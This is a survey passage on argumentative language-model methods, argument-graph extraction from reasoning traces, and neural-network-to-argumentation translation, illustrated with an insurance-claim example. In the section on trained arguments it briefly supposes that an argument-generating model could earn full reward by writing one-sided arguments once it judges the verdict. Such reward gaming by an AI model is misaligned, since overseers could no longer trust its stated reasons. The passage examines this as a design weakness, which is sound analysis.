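On StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini scores 66% when its answer depends only on the arguments and 74% when its own confidence is the root. It also scores 74% when it gives its confidence without writing any arguments. Adding arguments to its confidence therefore doesn't improve the overall score, though the two methods that score 74% may still disagree on individual claims.

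The full results are similar. Averaged over all 22 pairs of model and claim set, accuracy is 61.0% for arguments with a neutral root, 66.4% for confidence alone and 66.7% for the two combined. Adding arguments to the model's confidence helps in ten pairs, hurts in six and makes no difference in six. Chain-of-thought averages 68.9%. Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain-of-thought, with the advantage that their decisions follow from inspectable arguments. That is a fair description of the version with an estimated root, but most of its accuracy comes from the model's initial confidence in the claim, which no argument in the graph justifies.

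Even the small gain may depend on the prompts. Freedman and colleagues chose the prompts for both the baselines and ArgLLMs by testing Mistral and Mixtral on separate samples of TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. In the main test, adding arguments to confidence at depth 1 raised accuracy by about two points on average for those two models on those two datasets, but brought no gain across the other 18 pairs of model and dataset.

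Deeper trees don't help much either. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 triples the number of arguments, but on average it adds about one point with a neutral root and subtracts a little under one point with an estimated root.

These models are now old, but the little evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that newer ones write and rate arguments better. Han and colleagues ran an ArgLLM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the debate cases described earlier. It scored 65.69% at depth 1 and 64.64% at depth 2, compared with 74.38% for asking the same model directly. The task may partly explain the lower scores, since an ArgLLM generates its own arguments even though the participants have already supplied theirs.

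Han and colleagues' own method, which reached 78.41% accuracy on these cases, generates arguments from each speaker's viewpoint. It takes its root score from a second model, which is 76.99% accurate without arguments. The arguments therefore add about 1.4 percentage points in this more favourable design, and accuracy falls if the root score is neutral.

### Where the base scores come from

If arguments add so little, one possible cause is that the model rates them badly. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of getting a base score. The simplest is to ask the model, as Freedman and colleagues did. The other three sample ten versions of an argument and measure how much they agree, on the theory that a confident model repeats itself:

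- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- Eccentricity uses a separate model to judge which samples imply one another, and measures how far they lie from a common centre.
- LUQ, short for Long-text Uncertainty Quantification, also takes into account which samples contradict one another.

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the same three claim sets, at both depths and with both kinds of root, for a total of 36 configurations. Simply asking the model gave the best accuracy in 25 configurations and was not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. LUQ had the best accuracy in ten. All the models were small, and each configuration ran only once.

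Zhou and colleagues suggest that sampling methods are poor at comparing long and contentious texts. Another, simpler reason may be that a model that can give several good reasons for a claim will give different ones each time, and a method based on agreement will count that variety as uncertainty.

An estimated root can also hide bad argument ratings. On StrategyClaim at depth 1, Gemma 2 with semantic entropy scores 46.6% with a neutral root, which is worse than chance, but 66.6% with an estimated root.

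Accuracy on the final claim tests the argument ratings only indirectly, and nobody checked whether individual arguments deserved their scores. A model could do well by first classifying the claim as true or false and then giving high scores to every argument on that side.

Another approach is to train the ratings. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) keeps the root at 0.5 and trains one model to write arguments and another to score them. Each claim in the training data has a label: true (1), false (0) or uncertain (0.5). The scoring model rates the arguments, DF-QuAD turns the ratings into a strength for the claim, and training adjusts the model to bring that strength closer to the label. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, training can use the error in the final strength to calculate how each rating should change. An optional penalty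 discourages the model from giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument.

The model that writes the arguments learns by reinforcement. It produces several sets of arguments for a claim, and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward is 100 when the final strength falls in the range for the correct verdict, and decreases as the strength moves further from that range. On two sets of claims, the trained system did better than the earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with models that answer directly.

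Fixing the root at 0.5 removes the visible unargued judgement, but the generator may still make one before it writes the arguments. The reward depends on the verdict, not on whether the arguments are true or present both sides fairly. A generator that recognises a claim as false and then writes three strong attacks and one weak support would receive the full reward.

### Taking the arguments from documents

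ArgLLMs draw their arguments from what the model learned in training, so a supporting argument may rest on an invented fact. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved documents instead. In standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for relevant passages, and the language model reads them before it answers. In ArgRAG, the passages become the arguments, and the model only labels how they relate.

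The program retrieves five or ten passages and gives the claim and each passage a base score of 0.5. The language model marks each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program deletes the irrelevant ones. The model then lists which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. The program enters each of these relations in both directions, which creates loops, so it updates all the strengths repeatedly under quadratic energy until they settle. It judges the claim true if the claim's final strength is 0.5 or above.

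Without the links between passages, every passage would have the same strength, and the method would judge the claim true if at least as many passages supported it as contradicted it. Zhu and colleagues found that this simpler version did better than asking the model without documents, and that adding the links improved the results further. Using the search engine's relevance scores as base scores made the results worse, probably because a passage can match the wording of a claim and still be unreliable.

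ArgRAG was tested on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, with Wikipedia as the source, and on RAGuard, a set of claims by US presidential candidates, with Reddit discussions as the source. The figures below are for GPT-4.1-mini, and the methods that used passages from these sources were given ten.

| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Model reads the passages and answers | 67.0% | 71.6% |
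| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

Reading the passages made the model much worse on health claims, but arguing from them made it better. This is stronger evidence for using explicit arguments than the ArgLLM results. It may not hold for other material, though, because Han and colleagues found that ArgRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval on some fact-checking sets.

The root in ArgRAG is neutral, but the model's unargued judgement can still decide an answer. If the model marks every passage as irrelevant, the program asks it for a direct answer without documents. The accuracy figures combine these direct answers with the argued ones, so some of ArgRAG's accuracy may come from the model alone. The record of such a case should state that no argument decided it.

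The insurance case shows two more weak points, the first of which is how ties are handled. If the only passages are the loss adjuster's report of mould and the plumber's invoice, the claim "the damage was gradual" ends at exactly 0.5 and counts as true. So would the claim "the damage was sudden". An ArgLLM would count both claims as false, because it requires a strength above 0.5. In a tie, the wording of the claim and the choice between "above" and "at least" therefore implicitly determine who bears the burden of proof.

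ArgRAG is also weak at handling undercuts. An article on how fast mould grows doesn't show whether this tenant's damage was gradual, so the model may well mark it as irrelevant. ArgRAG would then delete it before looking for conflicts among the other passages, and U would never be added to the graph.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) also relies on external sources, but compiles them into a structured ontology in advance instead of searching for passages for each case.

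### Merging arguments from several models

A single model may omit an argument that another would have found. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects arguments from several models and combines them into one tree. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments about the claim and decide whether each one supports or opposes it. The program either keeps all the arguments or merges those with very similar meanings. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, then scores every argument for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, so no model scores its own arguments. DF-QuAD calculates the result.

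The root is again either neutral or scored, in this case by GPT-4o mini. These are the results at depth 1:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, neutral root | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, root scored by GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

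Scoring the root raised accuracy by an average of 13.31 points across all configurations, far more than any other design choice. With a neutral root, having a better model rate the arguments of three small models gives much lower accuracy than having the better model answer the question itself.

Yet the arguments do seem to help on TruthfulClaim, where MArgE with a scored root beats GPT-4o mini alone by 3.5 points. It also beats a majority vote among separate argument trees, one from each small model, by 1 to 3.5 points, so merging the trees works better than counting their verdicts. On MedClaim, however, using the arguments puts the result 4.5 points below GPT-4o mini alone. Ng and colleagues suspect that the small models know too little medicine. If so, even an external scorer didn't filter out their mistakes.

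Merging similar arguments lowered accuracy by 0.82 points on average. This is surprising because repetition can strongly inflate a DF-QuAD score. Perhaps an argument that three models generate independently is a little more likely to be sound, so merging the copies loses some information.

MArgE also takes a lot of computation. When two models supply the arguments, GPT-4o mini processes about 4,000 input tokens (units of text, roughly word fragments) per claim at depth 1 and over 11,000 at depth 2. Much of this comes from scoring each argument in a separate prompt.

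### What "faithful by construction" covers

The main selling point of these systems is faithfulness rather than accuracy. In the 2026 work on trained arguments, Freedman and colleagues describe the prediction as "faithful, by construction, to the arguments and scores determining the verdict". This is literally correct, because the verdict is a fixed function of the graph. Anyone with the arguments, scores and formula can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

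An ArgLLM's decision follows from its argument graph, which is an advantage over chain-of-thought. If the graph favours the tenant, so does the decision. A model that reasons in ordinary text can list several reasons for paying the tenant and then advise refusal, because nothing forces its answer to follow from its reasons.

In the original ArgLLM work, Freedman and colleagues compare the argument graph to a decision tree, whose rules are automatically a faithful explanation of what the tree does. But those rules cover every step from input to output, whereas an ArgLLM's graph is guaranteed to explain only how the output follows from the graph. As noted earlier, the postcode could affect which arguments the model writes. It could also change the scores without changing the arguments.

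Suppose two tenants submit files that differ only in postcode. The model writes the same S and A for both, and the root is neutral. For the first tenant it gives S 0.8 and A 0.6, so refusal scores 0.6. For the second it gives S 0.6 and A 0.8, so refusal scores 0.4. Each decision follows exactly from its graph, but the postcode caused the difference. Neither tenant could discover this from her own record, because a base score comes without an explanation. The insurer could discover it by running the same file with different postcodes and comparing the scores.

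The other systems leave similar gaps. A reader can check ArgRAG's passages against the original documents, but the model gives no reasons for marking a passage as irrelevant. In MArgE, a reader can see that GPT-4o mini gave an argument a score of 0.05, but not why it did.

A fixed formula also doesn't make the whole procedure repeatable. Freedman and colleagues ran their models with a setting that lets the output vary, so a second run on the same claim may produce different arguments and scores, and possibly a different verdict. The insurer can repeat the tenant's calculation exactly only if it has kept the graph.

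Some of this can be made visible with little extra work. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to its source passage, which would expose invented facts. The insurer can also calculate each decision twice, once with the estimated root and once with a neutral one. In the earlier example, refusal scored 0.72 with the model's own confidence and 0.4 without it. The insurer should then tell the tenant that the model's initial estimate already favoured refusal, and that its arguments alone would have decided the case in her favour.

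## Extracting an argument from a written reasoning trace

An ArgLLM writes each argument separately, so a program can put its output straight into a graph. But a reasoning trace is ordinary prose, so an insurer that relies on one has to extract its claims and the links between them. The extracted structure can include only the reasoning written in the trace, which may not be what caused the answer.

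### The procedure on a short trace

Suppose the model wrote eight sentences before advising refusal:

1. The photograph shows mould on the wall.
2. So the damage was gradual.
3. The tenant reported a burst pipe, which suggests sudden damage.
4. But her call notes place that pipe in the garage, so it does not explain the damage to this room.
5. Wait, that is wrong: those notes come from another customer's file.
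6. Mould can also form within days.
7. The policy excludes gradual damage.
8. The insurer should refuse to pay.

The first step is to split the sentences into atomic claims that each make one point. Sentences 3 and 4 each contain two. "Wait, that is wrong" withdraws something the model wrote earlier but makes no claim about the damage.

The next step is to label each claim with the number of the sentence it came from. Readers can use the number to find the original wording. The numbers also record the order of the claims, which matters because a claim may be asserted, withdrawn and later asserted again.

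The next step is to find what each claim depends on. Words like "so" help, but sentence 8 has none, and only its content shows that it depends on both 2 and 7. Claim 2 depends on claim 1 and on the unstated warrant that mould takes weeks to appear. The record should either show this gap or state the warrant and label it as reconstructed.

The next step is to mark conflicts and withdrawn claims. "That" in sentence 5 could refer to several things, but the rest of the sentence is about the notes, so the withdrawn point is the one about the garage. Withdrawn claims stay in the record because the objection applies again if the notes turn out to be the tenant's. Sentence 6 seems to undercut the step from mould to gradual damage, but this isn't explicit in the trace, so the link is also an interpretation.

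| Claim | Content | Depends on | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is mould on the wall | | |
| 2 | The damage was gradual | 1 and an unstated warrant | Conflicts with 3b |
| 3a | The tenant reported a burst pipe | | |
| 3b | The damage was sudden | 3a | Conflicts with 2 |
| 4a | Her call notes place the pipe in the garage | | Withdrawn in sentence 5 |
| 4b | The pipe does not explain the damage to this room | 4a | Undercuts the step from 3a to 3b; withdrawn with 4a |
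| 5 | The notes come from another customer's file | | Attacks 4a |
| 6 | Mould can form within days | | Undercuts the step from 1 to 2 |
| 7 | The policy excludes gradual damage | | |
| 8 | The insurer should refuse to pay | 2 and 7 | |

The last step is to check the graph against the text and calculate which arguments stand. The trace contains S, A and U from the earlier sections, an objection to A about the garage (G), and the correction about the notes (N). Nothing attacks N or U. N defeats G and U defeats S, so A has no attackers left and the grounded extension is {N, U, A}. No argument for refusal stands, yet the model advised refusal. Either the model raised an objection and then ignored it, or the extractor misread sentence 6, so someone should reread that sentence before reporting a fault in the model's reasoning.

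### Extracting graphs from puzzle traces

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) automated much of this procedure for logic puzzles, where a program can check the claims. Their benchmark has 21 types of grid puzzle, including Sudoku, at four difficulty levels. GPT-5, the best of the four models they tested, solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest. Because closed models usually hide their traces, the researchers extracted graphs only from three open models: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. The graph results come from one puzzle type, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch.

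The extractor finds claims in two ways. In the first, a program searches the sentences for fixed patterns and GPT-5.2 completes the matches. In the second, GPT-5.2 extracts claims from scratch. GPT-5.2 then discards any claim in the combined list that no sentence contains. The extractor allows only certain kinds of claim, for example that a cell has a tent or that a row has exactly one tent left to place.

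GPT-5-mini adds the edges one claim at a time, using only the trace up to that point. For each claim, it can choose at most one rule from a short list, such as "this cell is empty because it touches a tent", and has to name earlier claims as the premises. If the trace relies on a premise that isn't among the extracted claims, GPT-5-mini enters a placeholder. If no rule fits, the claim counts as stated rather than derived.

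A program then compares each claim about a cell with the solution, and each claim about the clues with the puzzle. It skips claims about the partly filled grid, which are on average less than 15% of the total. No program checks the edges, so Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 of the rule applications by hand. They found 151 (75.5%) fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise rather than containing an invented link. Full correctness is a strict standard, but errors accumulate across steps. If they were independent, a five-step derivation would be fully correct only about a quarter of the time.

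The edges record inference and restatement, but not attack. When a model tests an assumption, the extractor puts the resulting claims in a separate branch. If the branch ends in a contradiction, the extractor adds "contradiction" as a claim, with the conflicting claims as its premises, and a rule adds the negation of the assumption to the main line. This works for puzzles because an assumption that leads to a contradiction must be false. The mould and the burst pipe also point to opposite conclusions, but both can be real. The format also has no link for an undercut like sentence 6.

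### Measuring how focused a trace is

Berdoz and colleagues use the graphs to calculate what they call reasoning flow efficiency. Imagine dividing one unit of mass equally among the claims that have no premises. The mass flows along the edges and splits equally wherever a claim leads to several others. Adding up the mass that passes through each claim, and dividing by the total for all claims, gives each claim a share p. The entropy H = −Σ p log p is high when the shares are nearly equal. If the graph has |V| claims and the bare statement of the solution takes |C*| claims, the efficiency is:

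η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

A puzzle with one empty cell has |C*| = 1, and its trace might contain three observations and the solution. If all three observations lead to the solution, each carries a mass of 1/3 and the solution carries 1. The shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and the entropy is 1.79 bits. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the efficiency is (2 − 1.79) / 2, or about 0.10. If only one observation leads to the solution and the other two lead to no other claim, all four claims have a share of 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits and the efficiency is 0.

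Berdoz and colleagues describe low entropy as a sign that the reasoning follows a single path. But a straight chain of four claims also has an efficiency of 0, because the same mass passes through every claim. The formula gives higher scores when many premises converge on a few conclusions, which is not quite the same as directness.

They calculated these correlations with efficiency from 85 traces that solved a Tents puzzle:

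| Property of the trace | Correlation with efficiency |
|---|---|
| Share of the graph that supports the solution | 0.55 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 0.33 |
| Depth of the first wrong claim | 0.28 |
| Restatements per claim | 0.27 |
| Length in tokens | −0.05 |
| Number of claims in the graph | −0.33 |

Length therefore barely predicts efficiency, though longer traces contain more checking relative to the reasoning that supports the solution (a correlation of 0.53). In a small comparison on Tents, ten failed traces were on average 57% less efficient than 35 successful ones from puzzles of the same sizes.

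The scores are only comparable between graphs built the same way. In a stability test on Kimi's traces, average efficiency was about 0.95 when the graph included the solution claims that a program had extracted, and 0.15 when it left them out. An insurer should also be careful about treating high efficiency as a virtue, because a model that considers and answers the tenant's objections will write more claims that don't lead to its conclusion.

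### Predicting failure from the shape of the graph

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) moves beyond puzzles to graduate-level science questions and the broader MMLU-Pro exam. Its system, CoT2Graph, splits a trace into steps at words such as "therefore" and "wait". For each pair of steps, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels the later step's relation to the earlier one as inference, background, observation, meta-reflection, repetition or no relation, and rates the strength of the relation from 0 to 10.

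The list has no label for attack, so a step that begins "wait, that is wrong" fits best under meta-reflection, which covers planning and checking. The graph would then show that sentence 5 comments on sentence 4, but not that sentence 5 withdraws it.

Banfi and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the edges of a graph, to predict whether a trace ends in the right answer. The network is given each step's position and connections but none of the text. On science questions answered by a 7B DeepSeek model, the network's predictions were correct 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an earlier tree-based method and 65.9% for a predictor that uses only the trace's length. A model that averages the features of the steps and edges without following the connections reached 68.4%, so following them added only about two percentage points.

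The researchers then looked for the steps that mattered most to the network's predictions. In correct traces, these steps were mostly in the first quarter, where the model plans and divides up the problem. In incorrect traces, they were more often in the middle, where steps combine many earlier lines of reasoning. These patterns explain the network's predictions, but Banfi and colleagues point out that they do not establish that such steps cause wrong answers.

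The graph's shape is also a poor indicator of whether a step is true. A similar network recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps that contained an error or an unsupported claim. That makes sense because changing "mould can form within days" to "mould can form within minutes" doesn't change any of the graph's edges.

### Merging graphs from several traces

A model that answers the same question several times will write different traces. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that correct steps tend to recur while mistakes vary. Their method, CRAFT, generates five traces and removes steps with unusual vocabulary. A language model turns each trace into a graph, and a program merges the five graphs and drops weakly supported edges and any steps left unconnected. The language model then writes a new trace by following the merged graph.

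In tests of formal logic and competition mathematics, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved 73.4% of a set of olympiad problems, against 65.8% for the next-best method. But agreement between traces explains only part of the gain. When the researchers used one trace instead of five, accuracy fell by at most 6.1 points, and on one dataset it rose slightly.

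The filter is a problem for contested decisions. An edge gets a weight between 0 and 1 in each trace that contains it and 0 in the others, and the program drops it if the average is below 0.3. An edge that appears in only one of five traces can average at most 0.2, so the program always removes it. If only one trace mentions that mould can form within days, U loses its link to the argument and disappears. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't guarantee correctness and that merging can amplify a mistake that most traces share. The merged graph also doesn't describe how the model reasoned on any one occasion. An insurer could still use several traces to collect possible objections if it kept the rare ones.

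### Training a model to write the graph itself

Extraction is unnecessary if the model writes its reasoning as a graph. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) to output a list of numbers and operations instead of prose. The list forms a graph because each operation is written with references to its inputs, and a program runs it to get the answer. The researchers first trained the models on example graphs, then used reinforcement learning to reward valid graphs, correct answers and overlap with a reference graph.

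The table gives average accuracy on three sets of problems. GSM8k+ consists of school word problems in which the researchers changed the meaning of +, −, × and ÷, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. A program generates the iGSM problems, and MATH comes from school competitions.

| Problems | Prose, trained on worked solutions | Prose, reinforcement learning | Graph, reinforcement learning |
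|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH | 40% | 61% | 19% |

Senatorov and colleagues think memorisation partly explains the poor result on MATH, because they found signs that many of its problems were in the models' training data.

In one experiment, the models also had to state an answer after the graph. On GSM8k+, running Qwen3 4B's graphs gave the right answer 44.3% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time and matched the answers to the original, unmodified problems 42.0% of the time. The model could build a correct graph and then, apparently, answer from memory. A system of this kind should therefore take its answer from running the graph, not from what the model writes afterwards.

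The method suits tasks that a program can compute. A solver can run rules r1 to r4 from the insurance case, so they could serve as an executable graph. But running them won't show whether mould is good evidence of an old leak. A prose trace may contain doubts about this that the fixed format leaves out.

### How extraction goes wrong

An extractor may fill in a missing warrant and present it as the model's own. This error is easy to spot if every claim needs a quotation, because the trace has no sentence to quote for the added warrant. An extractor may also find an inference where the model only made an assertion. Berdoz and colleagues' instructions encourage GPT-5-mini to treat a claim as derived even if its premises are missing, so a graph with many placeholders may contain more reasoning than the trace does.

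The damage from merging distinct claims is harder to see. "The tenant reported a burst pipe" and "a pipe burst" look alike, but evidence that no pipe burst doesn't show that she never reported one. CoT2Graph merges repetitions in chains, so if step 2 repeats step 1 and step 3 repeats step 2, all three become one, even if the model that labels the edges did not label step 3 as repeating step 1. It also joins any fragment shorter than 100 characters to the next step. This suits long traces, but it could reduce the eight sentences above to two steps, with the withdrawal, the point about mould and the refusal all in the second. An analyst can catch a bad merger by listing the original sentences behind each claim and checking whether each could replace the others without changing the argument.

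An extractor that looks only for the path to the answer will drop abandoned branches and asides. In the insurance trace, this changes which arguments stand:

| Sentences left out | Grounded extension | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | {N, U, A} | Rejected |
| 6 | {N} | Undecided |
| 5 and 6 | {G, S} | Accepted |

If the extractor misses sentence 6, S and A are deadlocked. If it also misses the correction in sentence 5, the withdrawn point about the garage defeats the tenant's argument and the refusal looks well founded. A sentence supports every claim in this last graph, so checking quotations won't reveal the error, but listing the sentences that have no claim attached will.

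The graph may also change from one run to the next. Berdoz and colleagues extracted claims from each trace three times and measured the overlap between runs, which is the number of claims two runs share divided by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.98 for a Qwen3 trace, 0.89 for a Kimi trace and 0.79 for a DeepSeek trace. They also report that efficiency varies by only 1.9% when different models do the extraction. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where average efficiency for Qwen3's traces ranges from 0.15 to 0.29 depending on the extractor.

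### Checks when there is no answer key

A program can verify whether a puzzle cell should contain a tent, but not whether the damage was gradual. Several checks still work because they test only whether the graph matches the text, not whether the claims are true.

A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the trace and list the sentences that no claim covers. It can also check some claims against the file, such as the claim that the policy contains the exclusion. The insurer can repeat the extraction, preferably with a different model, and calculate which arguments stand in each version. Comparing these results matters more than measuring how far the claims overlap, because two graphs that differ by a single undercut can support opposite decisions. If the refusal's status differs between versions, a person should read the trace.

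People can check an extractor by labelling a sample of links without seeing its labels. Banfi and colleagues did this for 95 pairs of steps, and Llama's labels matched the majority label of three annotators for 85.3% of the pairs. However, one annotator was an author, another was a Claude model, and the pairs came from only three traces. Of the 19 pairs that Llama labelled unrelated, the majority labelled three as related. A trace of 62 steps, the average in their main dataset, has 1,891 pairs, so even a much lower error rate would mean many missed relations. The sample should therefore include pairs that the extractor left unlinked.

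Another way to test an extractor is to start from a known argument structure. Ling and colleagues turned 500 formal proofs into numbered traces and asked three models to recover the dependencies. The models did about equally well and often recovered every dependency in a trace. Those traces had no reversals or missing premises, so real ones are probably harder. An insurer could run a more difficult test by writing arguments about invented claims files and turning them into prose with withdrawn points and unstated warrants. It could then count how many of the original links the extractor recovers.

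## Translating a trained neural network into arguments

If a trace omits the postcode, a graph extracted from that trace will omit it too. Another line of research builds the graph from the trained network itself instead of from text, with neurons as arguments and the connections between them as attacks and supports.

### Neurons as arguments

Suppose the insurer scores claims with a small neural network instead of a language model. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. The input layer holds facts from the file as numbers, one or more hidden layers follow, and an output neuron gives the score for refusal. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results and its own bias (a number), and applies an activation function to the total.

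Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that this is also a way of calculating strengths in a QBAF:

| In the network | In the argument graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Connection with a positive weight | Support |
| Connection with a negative weight | Attack |
| Bias | Base score |
| Output of the neuron | Strength |

The translation is simplest with the logistic activation function, which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1:

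strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = bias + the sum of weight × strength over all attackers and supporters

If an argument has no attackers or supporters, z equals the bias. The base score is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−bias)), and a bias of 0 gives a neutral base score of 0.5.

Suppose the refusal neuron has a bias of 0 and two inputs. The mould input has a weight of +2, which makes it a supporter, and a value of 1.0, because the photograph clearly shows mould. The pipe input has a weight of −1, which makes it an attacker, and a value of 0.5, because the tenant has only partly documented the burst pipe. Then z = 0 + 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which gives refusal a strength of about 0.82. With a bias of −2, the base score would be about 0.12, and the same evidence would raise the strength of refusal only to 0.38.

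An MLP has no loops, so a program can calculate the strengths layer by layer. Potyka points out that the network performs the same steps when it processes a case, so each argument's final strength equals its neuron's output. Unlike an ArgLLM's graph, the MLP's graph therefore covers the whole calculation from the input numbers to the score.

The formula also works on ordinary argument graphs. Potyka checked it against 14 properties that researchers want strengths to have, such as that a new attacker never makes its target stronger. The formula satisfies all of them, except that base scores of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. In a graph with loops, such as one where S and A attack each other, the strengths are sure to settle if the largest weight times the largest number of attackers and supporters of any one argument is below 4.

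On the loop-free insurance graph from the earlier section, with weights of 1 and −1, this formula gives refusal a score of 0.55 without the tenant's objection U and 0.53 with it. DF-QuAD gave 0.60 and 0.40. U would need a base score above 0.98 to overturn the refusal, so this formula is even less favourable to the tenant than quadratic energy. The 14 properties don't determine which formula is right for her case, because they concern how the numbers depend on one another and a formula can satisfy them all regardless of the content of the arguments.

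According to Potyka, the main obstacle to using the translation as an explanation is that the networks are so large and dense that they remain hard to understand. An MLP with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 12,100 connections if every neuron connects to the whole next layer, and each connection becomes an attack or a support. Potyka saw more immediate use in the reverse process, in which researchers build a small argument graph, convert it into a network and train its base scores and weights on data. *Deep Arguing* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the strengths in its graphs.

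### Merging neurons that behave alike

One response to the obstacle is to shrink the network before translating it. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of cases and record the output of each hidden neuron.
2. Group the neurons within each layer that give similar outputs.
3. Replace each group with one neuron, averaging the biases and incoming weights and adding up the outgoing weights.
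4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

Merging two neurons loses some information unless they always give the same output. Suppose two hidden neurons output 0.9 and 0.7 for the tenant's file, and their links to refusal have weights of +2 and −2. Together they add 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.4 to the total for refusal. Merging them adds their outgoing weights, which gives 0, so both the support and the attack disappear from the graph.

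Researchers measure this loss in two ways. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original and the smaller network. Structural unfaithfulness compares each hidden neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. Both measures have a local version, which gives more weight to cases similar to the one being explained. The structural measure matters because, as *SpArX* points out, an explanation can match a network's inputs and outputs without reflecting how the network works inside. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni found in experiments that their graphs were more faithful than existing explanations, but they didn't test whether people could understand the graphs.

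Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, reduce the loss by compressing one layer at a time and recalculating the outputs before grouping the next layer. They tested this on networks that diagnose breast cancer from 30 measurements. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104, but structural unfaithfulness fell only from 0.4342 to 0.4084. The method therefore did more to preserve the network's answers than its internal workings.

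Merging neurons changes the influence rankings of links more than those of the neurons themselves. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, scored the influence of each argument and each link on the output before and after merging, using four small datasets. With 20% compression, 58% to 88% of the ten most influential arguments stayed in the top ten, depending on the dataset, compared with only 25% to 31% of the ten most influential links. On average, a link's rank moved by about 30% of the length of the list, close to the 33% or so expected from shuffling a long list at random.

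The contrast in these results is a little exaggerated, because the tests on links used much smaller networks. Link scores before and after merging also have a correlation of around 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with such large changes in rank. Still, a reader of an argument graph mainly wants to know what supports and attacks what, and compression seems to preserve these relations least well.

Corrections to the small graph don't transfer well to the original network either. Peacock and colleagues calculated how the graph's weights would have to change to produce a chosen output, then spread those changes over the network's connections. The network then gave the chosen output in only 2% to 21% of cases, though its output usually moved in the right direction.

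The translation can introduce errors in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 has a base score of 0, which the rule that Kim and Lee take from SpArX converts back into a bias of 0. If the neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1.5, the neuron outputs 0.5, but the corresponding argument has a final strength of 1.5. Recording the original bias next to the base score avoids the error.

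### Giving the nodes readable content

A small graph is still unreadable if its nodes are called "neuron 1" and "neuron 2". DAX, the method developed in *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020), addresses this by selecting some of the network's layers and attaching words or pictures to their neurons. Each DAX graph explains a single prediction.

The analyst first chooses which neurons, or groups of neurons, will appear in the graph as arguments. A program then labels the influences between them as attacks or supports and gives each argument a strength. Finally, the analyst decides how much of the graph to show and what should represent each node.

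The main test used a network that sorts news articles into four topics. It has 20 filters, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. The program works backwards from the predicted topic using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons that contributed to it. A filter with a positive share supports the topic, one with a negative share attacks it, and the size of the share is its strength. In *LRP-based argumentative explanations for neural networks*, Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues also explore using LRP to set strengths in networks read as QBAFs.

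The graph for one article had 73 arguments. DAX shows only the three strongest supporters and attackers, and represents each filter by a word cloud of the training-article phrases that activated it most. One graph for a large image classifier had 1,472,224 arguments, most of them pixels, and users saw eight of the 512 filters. In a third network, which predicts reoffending, Albini and colleagues also marked a support as critical if the neuron it supports would switch off without it. In the insurance network, this label could show whether a hidden neuron depends on the mould or on the postcode.

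To test fidelity, Albini and colleagues compared pairs of similar inputs that received similar outputs. The network's hidden activity still differed by 19% to 41% on average, so faithful explanations of the two inputs should sometimes differ too. When they kept only the pairs with similar hidden activity, the differences between the explanations shrank by 32% to 56%. This test is fairly easy for DAX to pass, since DAX calculates the strengths of its arguments from that same activity. Passing it doesn't show that the few arguments a user sees determined the answer.

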